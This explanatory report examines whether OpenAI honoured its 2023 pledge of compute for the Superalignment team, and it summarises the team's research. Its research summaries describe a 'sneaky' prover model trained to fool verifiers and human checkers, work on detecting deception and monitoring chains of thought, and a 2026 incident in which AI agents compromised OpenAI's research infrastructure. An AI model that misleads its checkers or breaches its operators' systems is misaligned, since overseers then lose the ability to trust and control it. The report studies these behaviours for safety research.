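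These posts are the best single piece of evidence that the team was short of compute. Leike ran the team and made the claim under his own name the day after he left. He joined Anthropic later that month, so he was working for a competitor when he spoke to Farrow and Marantz two years later. But his posts are vaguer than the anonymous accounts. In them he did not mention the 20 percent, say how much compute the team had, or accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise.

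### The end of the team and OpenAI's reply

According to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Bloomberg reported on the day of Leike's posts that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold it into its broader research. According to Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*, OpenAI told Bloomberg it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts" to help the company meet its safety goals. About 25 people were still on the team. Kahn wrote that after Leike resigned, OpenAI told them it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

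OpenAI, however, said the integration had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If that is right, OpenAI started breaking up the team while Leike was still running it, and his departure did not cause the change. Both accounts could be true if managers began moving the work in April and told the whole team only in May. OpenAI had some reason to prefer the earlier date, since it made the team's end look planned rather than a reaction to losing both leaders in a week.

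Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams, and the companies argued that safety work does more good throughout a company than in a separate group. Critics told Axios that a dedicated team is the best way to make sure safety work gets resources and a say in decisions. The Superalignment team's experience offers little support for the critics' view, because it was a dedicated team and, by its members' accounts, got few resources. But it did have its own budget, which people could compare with the pledge. After the reassignment, outsiders could no longer ask what share of compute a single team had.

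Altman first replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, that the company was committed to doing it, and that he would post something longer. On Saturday, Brockman published a longer response signed "Sam and Greg". They thanked Leike and said that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns and that it needed to keep raising the level of its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

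Neither post gave a figure for the team's compute or disputed that the team had been short of it. Kahn read the longer post as a change of direction. In it, Altman and Brockman stressed rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theoretical ways to ensure the safety of future, more powerful models, which had been the Superalignment team's job.

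Kahn published his investigation on Tuesday 21 May, a week after Sutskever's exit.

### Why so few people gave their names

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, which for many was most of their pay. It told departing employees that they would forfeit the equity they had already earned unless they signed a separation agreement. The agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, which let OpenAI take back the equity of anyone who signed and then publicly criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed.

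Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, after Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Altman said he had not known about the provision on taking back equity and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never enforced it and was already changing its exit paperwork. Former employees worried about what they had signed, he added, could come to him to have it changed.

All of Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because, they said, they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. Readers therefore can't check how senior the sources were, whether they had personal quarrels with the leadership, or how many were present for discussions of GPU requests. Kahn presumably knew, and he reported that the sources disagreed about when the shortage began, which is some reason to trust his account of what they agreed on.

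The agreements also allowed former employees to praise OpenAI's treatment of the team but not to criticise it. The small number of named critics in May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that few people had complaints, and a departing employee's praise is poor evidence of what that person thought. Sutskever's warm farewell may have been sincere, but an unhappy colleague would have had a strong financial reason to write something similar.

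Leike criticised the company under his own name while the terms were still causing this fear. Under the rules Kahn describes, this put his equity at risk whether or not he had signed. People rarely take such a risk for a complaint they don't believe, so his was probably sincere.

Fear of losing equity does not explain all the silence. By April 2026, nearly two years after Altman's promise to fix the paperwork, Leike had spoken on the record to The New Yorker, but the four people who gave the 1 to 2 percent figure were still anonymous. Some of them may still have worked at OpenAI, or with people who did.

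### Departures by August 2024

More people left over the summer. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI were gone. The figure came from Kokotajlo, not from Fortune's own count. He said about 30 people had worked on these risks and about 16 remained.

Goldman named eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike: OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Burns, Kirchner and Wu had all worked on the Superalignment team's December paper, as had Aschenbrenner, so the losses included several members of the team that OpenAI had reassigned in May.

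Kokotajlo's numbers are probably about right, since these ten people and he make up most of the roughly 14 departures he counted. But he had left in April and relied on what he could learn from outside, including from friends who still worked at OpenAI. The total also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. His 30 people came from several teams and are not the same group as the 25 OpenAI reassigned.

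He was more cautious about why they had left. He said the departures were not coordinated and that he thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, but he could not speak for all of them. He himself had considered leaving before November 2023, and the board crisis, after which three safety-minded directors were gone, "sort of sealed the deal". His other reasons, he said, were that people who focused on the safety of future systems were becoming marginal and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about risks.

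An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's count in the statement. OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee in May to make recommendations on critical decisions, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board.

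Some of the team's research continued at OpenAI after the team ended. Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Goldman did not report how much compute those projects had.

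## What did the team achieve, and what did the shortage cost?

The Superalignment team published its best-known paper in December 2023, and three more of its projects came out in June and July 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded it. The team made measurable progress on several parts of its research plan but had not come close to building an automated alignment researcher, which Leike did not expect until about 2026. Leike and one of Kahn's sources said a shortage of compute had held the research back, but neither named an experiment it had prevented.

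### A weak model teaching a strong one

A superhuman model might write a million lines of code that no human rater could check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found a way to study that situation before such models existed. They used a small language model in place of the human rater and a larger one, up to GPT-4, in place of the superhuman model, to see whether the large model would outperform its weak supervisor.

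There was some reason to expect the model to do better than its supervisor. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to draw out this knowledge. But training on a supervisor's labels rewards the model for reproducing them, mistakes included, so a capable model might learn to imitate its supervisor.

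The researchers trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, and some of its labels were wrong. They trained the large model, which they called the student, on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. That copy's score, the strong ceiling, showed how well the large model could do with perfect supervision.

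They measured success by the performance gap recovered, which is how far the student got from its supervisor's score towards the ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 percent of the questions correctly, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student gets 75 percent. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. If it had only matched its supervisor, it would have recovered none of the gap.

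The team ran this experiment on 22 standard language benchmarks, chess puzzles and OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT. Pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, had used about ten million times as much compute for the largest models as for the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting.

When supervised by a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on the language benchmarks, which included questions about ethics, sentiment and common sense. The researchers then added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median recovery rose from about 25 percent to nearly 80. In the example above, 80 percent recovery would be a score of 84 percent. The extra term made smaller students slightly worse.

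Chess puzzles were harder. Students recovered almost none of the performance gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40 percent when the two models were close in size. The team therefore tried bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. Using two intermediate models worked better than training the student directly on the smallest model's labels, especially for the largest students.

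The bootstrapping experiments were an early test of an idea central to Leike's plan, that each generation of models could help align the next. Bootstrapping helped only slightly in preliminary tests on the language benchmarks and not at all on the ChatGPT data. The test was also narrow, because the intermediate models only passed on labels, while Leike wanted his automated researcher to invent better alignment methods.

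The worst results came from reward modelling, the task closest to how OpenAI aligned its products. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and RLHF uses its predictions to train the chatbot. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20. In the example, 10 percent recovery would lift the score from 60 to 63 percent. Training the student first on the conversations without the human preferences raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, as Leike had argued before the experiment.

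They also found that students learned their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse before finishing its first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the performance gap on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which no one would have for a superhuman model's work.

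The researchers gave two reasons their results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4's pretraining data also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, while superhuman abilities may have no such examples and be harder to draw out. None of the methods worked in every setting, and the researchers presented them as proofs of concept.

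The results also do little to answer Mowshowitz's worry about deceptive systems, because the students in this experiment had no hidden aims.

### Ten million dollars for outside research

OpenAI also paid outside researchers to work on the problem. In 2023 it launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The programme offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised them an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

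Demand for OpenAI's grants was high. An Oxford engineering group that won one for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, put the acceptance rate below 2 percent, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). The university announced the grant, which was to fund a doctoral student's research, in November 2024, six months after the Superalignment team had ended.

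By Farrow and Marantz's account, the compute pledge was potentially worth more than a hundred times as much as the grant programme. The grants could bring new people into the field, but they could not make up for the missing GPUs inside OpenAI, where researchers could experiment on GPT-4.

### Model-written critiques of code

A footnote in each of the four papers names the group within Superalignment that did the work. The December paper came from the generalization group. The scalable oversight group trained CriticGPT, a model to help people find mistakes in computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

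To train a critic, the researchers needed to know whether it had missed anything, so they paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Contractors could try a version of the critic as they worked, and the researchers asked them to choose bugs it sometimes missed. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, by RLHF.

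Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases for code with naturally occurring errors, and in over 80 percent for code with planted bugs. The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They were typical of the people OpenAI paid to check ChatGPT's training data, but OpenAI could have found better reviewers.

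CriticGPT also found mistakes outside its training. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, they asked a person to review the example with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time.

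This was more realistic than OpenAI's earlier experiment with flaws in written summaries. CriticGPT often reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than the model did alone and caught about as many bugs. The code samples were short, and the researchers assumed, but did not show, that training a chatbot on the improved feedback would make it better. They also warned that critic models might introduce new biases into the data.

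### Looking inside GPT-4

The interpretability group tried to break GPT-4's internal activity down into parts that people could understand. OpenAI's 2023 project had tried to explain individual neurons, but most of its explanations were poor. One difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of activity that might each have a single meaning.

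A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns many such combinations, called features. It reconstructs the model's activity at one point using only a few features at a time. The group's version kept a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. The largest one had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

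To see how much the autoencoder missed, the group replaced GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and measured how well the model predicted text. GPT-4 then did only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its pretraining compute. Many of the autoencoder's features also still responded to things with no obvious connection to each other.

The group solved a practical problem with autoencoders. As they get larger, many of their features stop responding to anything, which wastes compute. Researchers at Anthropic had trained an autoencoder with 34 million features, but only 12 million were active. OpenAI's autoencoder was much smaller, but only 7 percent of its features were inactive, which left about 15 million active.

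### Solutions that people can check

The last of the four projects came from a group called Superalignment Games. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model only to get the right answers to school maths problems made its working hard to follow. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were correct.

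The group's remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which judged whether the prover's solutions were correct. In the main experiment the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size. The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it was told to be helpful and with wrong ones when it was told to be sneaky. They then trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far and repeated the game.

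Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. To see whether people benefited too, the group gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as the game went on. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. The contractors also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though this finding came from a pilot study that the group said had design flaws.

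The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. In 2023, Leike had told AXRP host Filan that such a loss would matter for a chatbot competing in the market but much less for an automated alignment researcher, which only had to be useful to OpenAI. The game also needed problems with known answers, which the hardest alignment research lacks. The game worked badly when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size and when the two were the same size.

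None of the four projects was the adversarial test of hidden goals that Leike had planned. The sneaky prover came closest, but the researchers had told it to mislead and knew which solutions it had written.

The three later papers also show that OpenAI let at least some of the work continue after May 2024. Gao and colleagues thanked David Farhi for supporting them after Sutskever and Leike left. With less than a quarter of its four years gone, the team had published on three main parts of its plan: generalization, scalable oversight and interpretability. Leike had allowed two years just to settle on the right techniques, so the team was not obviously behind schedule.

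### What would more compute have bought?

The complaints from Leike and one of Kahn's sources are good evidence that the shortage slowed the research, but they don't show by how much.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with less compute than ChatGPT, and their compute budget limited how much ChatGPT data they could use for its reward model. In one test, a version of CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT, and they thought having less compute was part of the reason.

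They also wanted to find the best balance between catching real bugs and reporting false ones, but that would have meant collecting human feedback and training a separate chatbot for each setting, which they called "prohibitively expensive". Much of the money would probably have gone to contractors, so more GPUs would have covered only part of the experiment.

The autoencoder project had a stronger case for more GPUs. The researchers wanted to check whether their explanations of features were too broad. For example, an earlier method gave a high score to the explanation "stop" for a feature that responded only to "don't stop" and "can't stop". Checking for this kind of error with GPT-4 took a huge amount of computation, so they used a less demanding method that recognised only simple patterns of words. They also thought that larger autoencoders, more training data and better techniques might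 fix the features that still lacked a clear meaning.

Their results allow a rough estimate of what the full pledge would have added. The estimates of the team's share imply that it had between a tenth and a twentieth of the promised compute. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed to fully train a GPT-4 autoencoder grows with roughly the 0.65 power of its number of features. If the compute needed to process each token grows in proportion to the number of features, total compute grows with the 1.65 power. Ten to twenty times the compute would then train an autoencoder about four to six times as large, with some 65 to 100 million features. No one knows whether that would have made GPT-4's activity much easier to understand.

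The December experiment needed extra compute less. Burns and colleagues considered it an advantage that their method did not require expensive, state-of-the-art models. Their main unsolved problems were making the experiment more like supervising a superhuman model and explaining why the method worked so much better on some tasks than on others. Both problems needed new ideas, which more GPUs would have helped them test but not come up with.

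CriticGPT shows that a better method can replace a great deal of compute. By a rough extrapolation, a model with ordinary ChatGPT training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match its ability to find planted bugs.

Almost any machine learning paper mentions experiments that its authors lacked the resources to run, and none of these passages shows that OpenAI's refusals caused a particular limitation. Even with the full 20 percent, the team would have planned bigger experiments and eventually reached new limits. But the papers may understate the harm from the shortage, because ideas that the team dropped for lack of GPUs did not become papers.

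In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said the team could use large amounts of compute to give human raters AI assistance, run an automated interpretability method over a whole model, and eventually run many copies of an automated alignment researcher. But he said that if the only thing left to do was "go around asking for more GPUs", the problem would be mostly solved.

The third use, running an automated alignment researcher, would have needed by far the most compute, but it was impossible in 2023 and 2024 even without the shortage because GPT-4 was not good enough at research. The shortage probably meant smaller experiments, longer waits and fewer attempts at methods that might have been ready to scale up later. Losing the team's leaders and many of its researchers may have hurt the programme more, since they would have used the compute when it was most needed.

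### The research lines since 2024

GPT-4 is several generations old in 2026, and the team's numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the questions the team studied are still open. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical study from 2025, supports two of the December paper's warnings. It derives limits on how far a student model can surpass its weaker teacher and traces them mainly to the teacher's quality and the training objective. The teacher has to be accurate, and its confidence has to reflect how likely it is to be right. Too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student copy its errors.

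Some of the work continued at OpenAI and, with Leike, at Anthropic. If Irving's June 2026 assessment is right, neither company had solved the team's central problem by then.

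## Did OpenAI break the promise?

OpenAI broke its promise if it promised the compute to the Superalignment team. The wording better supports a promise to supply the compute for work on superintelligence alignment by any of its teams. In that case, OpenAI has until July 2027 to supply it, and outsiders can't tell how much it has supplied so far. Since 2024, OpenAI has said that it promised the compute to AI safety across the company and is keeping that promise.

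### The senators' question and OpenAI's reply

On 22 July 2024, two months after OpenAI disbanded the team, U.S. senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman about the company's safety and employment practices. The first of their twelve questions was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". In a footnote they cited OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's investigation in Fortune.

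If the answer was yes, the senators wanted OpenAI to describe the steps it had taken or would take, and if not, to give the percentage it was dedicating to AI safety research. They asked for answers by 13 August.

They had misdescribed the pledge. They left out the words "secured to date", which made it sound larger, and wrote "AI safety" where OpenAI had written "superintelligence alignment", which made it easier to keep. They also asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving one by answering yes.

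Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to US lawmakers on 31 July that the company had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period. He added that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* summarised this as a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, again omitting the limit to compute already secured.

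Altman himself dropped the limit in a post of 1 August, which NDTV reproduces. He wrote that "as we said last july" OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company. Taken literally, that is a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources. OpenAI had not promised that the previous July, nor had it said "at least" or "across the entire company".

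Neither man gave a percentage, an amount or a schedule. Kwon's passage on the pledge, as quoted at the time, did not describe any of the steps the senators had asked about.

Even after the letter, former employees who knew how much compute the team had received could not be sure that they could speak openly without being penalised. The senators had asked whether OpenAI would remove any terms it could use to punish critics, such as a power to exclude them from tender offers, the organised sales in which staff of a private company can cash in their shares. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer the question. It did promise not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones.

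### Does the 2023 text support OpenAI's defence?

Kwon was right that the pledge was not for one team alone. The announcement mentioned many teams, and Leike confirmed this to 80,000 Hours in August 2023, before anyone had accused OpenAI of withholding compute.

But Kwon also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety. The 2023 announcement does not support that change, because it kept the new effort separate from work on current models. For example, the compute used by a filter that stops ChatGPT from explaining how to make a bomb would count under Kwon's version but not under the announcement.

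The claim that OpenAI had "always intended" a company-wide commitment is also hard to reconcile with how people understood the pledge at the time. In a July 2023 opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20 percent of its compute "to its superalignment team". OpenAI did not correct this understanding in May 2024, either when Kahn asked it for comment or when Altman and Brockman published their long reply to Leike. If other teams were already using most of the pledged compute, the company could easily have said so.

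Murati doesn't seem to have given it either. According to The New Yorker, as relayed by Mowshowitz, she told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic. That would be an odd thing to say if the commitment was company-wide and OpenAI was meeting it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that graded AI companies on safety, called OpenAI's reply "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the pledge to be for Superalignment, though he had not found an explicit statement of this from OpenAI's leaders. He seems to have overlooked Leike's remark to 80,000 Hours. He also considered Kwon's description of the amount close to the most misleading way to say that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023 and that OpenAI could wait until 2027 to use it.

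Stein-Perlman later corrected himself. Citing the sentence about many teams, he wrote that OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team. He still thought the promise excluded the team that turns raw models into products, as well as near-term work by the teams that handle product safeguards and test for dangerous capabilities.

He stood by the rest of his criticism. He argued that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by denying the team both the compute and a plan for when it would come, even if the literal promise required nothing until 2027. This is a strong point, because researchers can't plan experiments around chips that may arrive in three years or never. He also wrote that the needs of other safety work were not the reason the team lacked compute, but he gave no evidence for that.

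### How much was due by May 2024?

The announcement set no yearly amounts, but an even schedule is one standard for judging the team's reported 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. Under that schedule, the team would have received a fixed amount of compute, which would have been a shrinking share of OpenAI's growing total even within the team's ten months.

If capacity tripled smoothly over a year, it was about 2.6 times its July 2023 level by mid-May 2024. Five percent of the July 2023 capacity was by then 5 ÷ 2.6, or about 2 percent of the current total. Over the whole ten months it averaged about 3 percent. The other amounts work out in the same way:

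| Amount promised | Average share of OpenAI's compute, July 2023 to May 2024 (%) | Share in mid-May 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including later growth | 20 | 20 |
| 20% of July 2023 capacity each year | 12 | 8 |
| 5% of July 2023 capacity each year | 3 | 2 |
| 1% of July 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Faster growth makes the fixed amounts a smaller share of the total. If capacity quadrupled, for instance, 5 percent a year would average 2.6 percent of the total and end at 1.5 percent. Counting chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received would raise the share.

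If the pledge meant 20 percent of July 2023 capacity every year, the team received between a twelfth and a sixth of what it was due. If it meant 5 percent a year, the team received between a third and two-thirds of what it was due over the whole period, and by May 2024 the higher of the reported figures was about what the pledge required. If the pledge followed the back-loaded schedule, with most of the compute due later, the team had already received more than it was due.

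The reported figure covers only the compute the Superalignment team used. Under the better-supported reading of the pledge, other teams' work on superintelligence alignment counts too. To bring the average up to 12 percent, those teams would have had to use 10 or 11 percent of OpenAI's compute, several times the Superalignment team's share. Work on that scale would have been hard to miss, and OpenAI has not pointed to any. But the other teams would have needed only 1 or 2 percent to bring the average up to 3 percent, which is quite possible if engineers were trying out oversight methods on the next model.

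The 1 to 2 percent figure also does not show that OpenAI was on course to miss the pledged total. On the best-supported reading, the pledge equals 2 percent of OpenAI's four-year compute supply if capacity triples in yearly steps. If capacity grows smoothly at the same yearly rate, the supply is larger, so the pledge equals only 1.1 percent of it.

OpenAI could therefore have kept the team's share unchanged and still supplied all the promised compute by July 2027, unless it had large orders outstanding when it made the pledge. Almost all of the compute would have come in the last two years. A researcher who joined in 2023 to work with a fifth of OpenAI's chips would have spent most of the project with a very small fraction of them.

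### A verdict for each reading

On the narrow reading, in which the compute was for the Superalignment team, OpenAI broke the promise regardless of when the compute was due. If it was due in even amounts over time, the team had received less than its share, going by the numbers its members gave. If most of it was due later, the team was not yet short, but OpenAI made it impossible to supply the rest when it disbanded the team. OpenAI could have kept the roughly 25 remaining members together under someone else after the team's leaders left, and Leike left partly over the compute, so the leaders' departure is a weak defense.

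The best-supported reading of the pledge is that OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute for superintelligence alignment by July 2027. On that reading, it has not yet broken the promise and may well keep it. If it also owed a fifth of its July 2023 capacity each year, it very probably fell behind in the first year. If it owed a twentieth each year, nobody outside the company can tell whether it fell behind.

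OpenAI's conduct was worse if it promised the team compute on request, because it then broke its promise each time it refused a well-founded request. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI routinely refused requests, but they did not describe the experiments the compute was for. Extra compute in 2027 would not make up for the refusals, because most of the people who made the requests have left.

The pledge's wording gives little support to the reading that OpenAI owed a fifth of all its compute every year, including compute it added later. Under that reading, OpenAI almost certainly broke the promise.

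On Kwon's version, OpenAI may be telling the truth, because safety compute can include so much. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that new monitoring of its AI systems increased their compute use by about 20 percent. That figure is unrelated to the pledge, but a system that needs 20 percent more compute with monitoring uses a sixth of its new total on monitoring. If OpenAI counted that as safety compute, it could get most of the way to 20 percent on those systems without doing any research on superintelligence.

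Mowshowitz objects to reading the pledge literally. He thinks OpenAI volunteered a valuable promise, let people act on it, and then told them it had never been realistic. If Murati's reported remark is accurate, that fairly describes what happened to the researchers who joined or stayed because of the pledge. Even if OpenAI eventually supplies all the promised compute, they lost the use of it in 2023 and 2024.

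### OpenAI's alignment compute since 2024

The most favourable evidence about later years comes from an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon. In an April 2026 post that Mowshowitz quotes, roon wrote that the alignment team still existed and was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". He was on the team himself, so he could know roughly how it compared with others. But he gave no number, and a programme can have more compute than most research teams while using a small part of a company's total.

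A small part of OpenAI's later compute would be enough to keep the promise. If capacity triples annually, a fifth of the company's July 2023 capacity is only about 2 percent of its compute in the year to July 2026. One of the company's best-supplied teams could plausibly use that much.

Someone then asked roon whether people on the team worked on what most would call existential safety, meaning preventing outcomes such as human extinction. He answered that they did so "no more or less than the original superalignment team". He said this work included looking for deceptive behaviour, training models to confess to misconduct, and supervising their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Leike's 2023 plan included looking for deception, so some of this work would count toward the original pledge.

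Mowshowitz agreed that the work was worth doing but called most of it mundane alignment, which improves current and near-future systems in the hope that the methods will carry over to stronger ones. He did not think OpenAI was seriously pursuing a workable strategy for superintelligence, or that it had honoured its commitments. But he had similarly doubted the Superalignment team's approach, so his objection is to the quality of the research plan and is little evidence of how much compute it gets.

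OpenAI's statements to The New Yorker, which Mowshowitz also relays, were less reassuring than roon's. Altman said "we still will run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative asked what they meant and said existential safety was "not, like, a thing". The representative may not have known the term, but it was a poor answer from a company that had written about human extinction in its announcement.

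Official sources give no figure for alignment compute. The closest is OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, which has data on how the company moved GPUs between projects that summer. After discovering in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI restricted the training of Astra, its most capable class of models. It tightened the restrictions on 7 August. In the training runs OpenAI analysed, the GPUs allocated to Astra fell by 59.2 percent over the following week, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decline.

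OpenAI also reported that from 20 July to 6 August most of Astra's reinforcement learning runs, measured by GPUs, were meant to test safety and security improvements. The company can evidently track each model's share of its GPUs to a fraction of a percent, and at least roughly what those GPUs are used for. It could therefore estimate alignment's share of compute, though it would first have to decide what counts as alignment work.

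That decision has become harder since 2023. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the pledge ends, and writes that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This resembles the Superalignment team's central goal. If OpenAI counted the whole project as alignment, it could claim to have exceeded the pledge many times over, even though the same system would also make its models more capable.

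In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that the company invests "heavily" in a range of methods for training models to be aligned, but he gives no compute figure. He also says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a policy statement written after the company paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, doesn't give a percentage for alignment either. But in it OpenAI says it decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the data is competitively sensitive. A rival could probably learn more from that data than from a single percentage for alignment, so commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding the percentage.

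The only recent official number is a headcount. OpenAI board member Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety there, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The teams he listed included product safeguards, preparedness, model policy and investigations, and he gave monitoring released models as an example of their work. That work falls under Kwon's version of the pledge. Most of these people probably don't work on superintelligence alignment, and a headcount is weak evidence of how many chips they use.

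### Why no court has ruled on the pledge

Kolter was testifying in Musk v. Altman, which was about a different promise. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he helped fund into a business that enriched them. The claims against them and OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and last contributed money in 2020, so the 2023 compute pledge could not have influenced his donations.

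The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also kept AI safety in general out of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers before the jurors came in, according to the Associated Press.

Safety staffing still came up because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. On 7 May they called Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024 and gave its members the chance to find other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She said it would be difficult to achieve the mission "without that kind of work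 being done".

Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed large amounts of compute to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The published account of her testimony does not mention the 20 percent. According to that account, she also said OpenAI told her in late 2024 that the Superalignment team had ended, but the company had confirmed this in May of that year. She or the reporter may have confused the two closures. Her testimony is about OpenAI's priorities and does not show how much compute the team received.

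On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury "did not rule on the merits". The verdict was unanimous but only advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, according to WMOT (2026), a public radio station. OpenAI can't cite the outcome as a finding that it kept its promises, because the jury never decided whether it had kept even the ones Musk sued over.

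Musk has said he will appeal, and Bloomberg Law describes the case's core claims as "untested". If he wins the appeal, a court may have to decide whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team could be evidence, but the court would not need to decide what "20% of the compute we've secured to date" meant or whether OpenAI supplied it.

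## Was commercial competition the reason?

Commercial competition probably contributed to the Superalignment team's shortage of compute, but it was not the only cause. The evidence best fits the view that OpenAI made the pledge partly to attract and keep researchers but never budgeted for it, so the team had to compete with other teams for GPUs every quarter. OpenAI says it is upholding a company-wide commitment. Even if that is right, it does not explain why the team OpenAI had called its chief bet reportedly got very little compute.

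### Four explanations and their predictions

OpenAI may have given GPUs to products and new models instead of the Superalignment team. If so, we would expect it also to have limited compute for other research that was not close to yielding a product, kept its best chips for work that made money, and allocated compute more generously as it acquired more chips.

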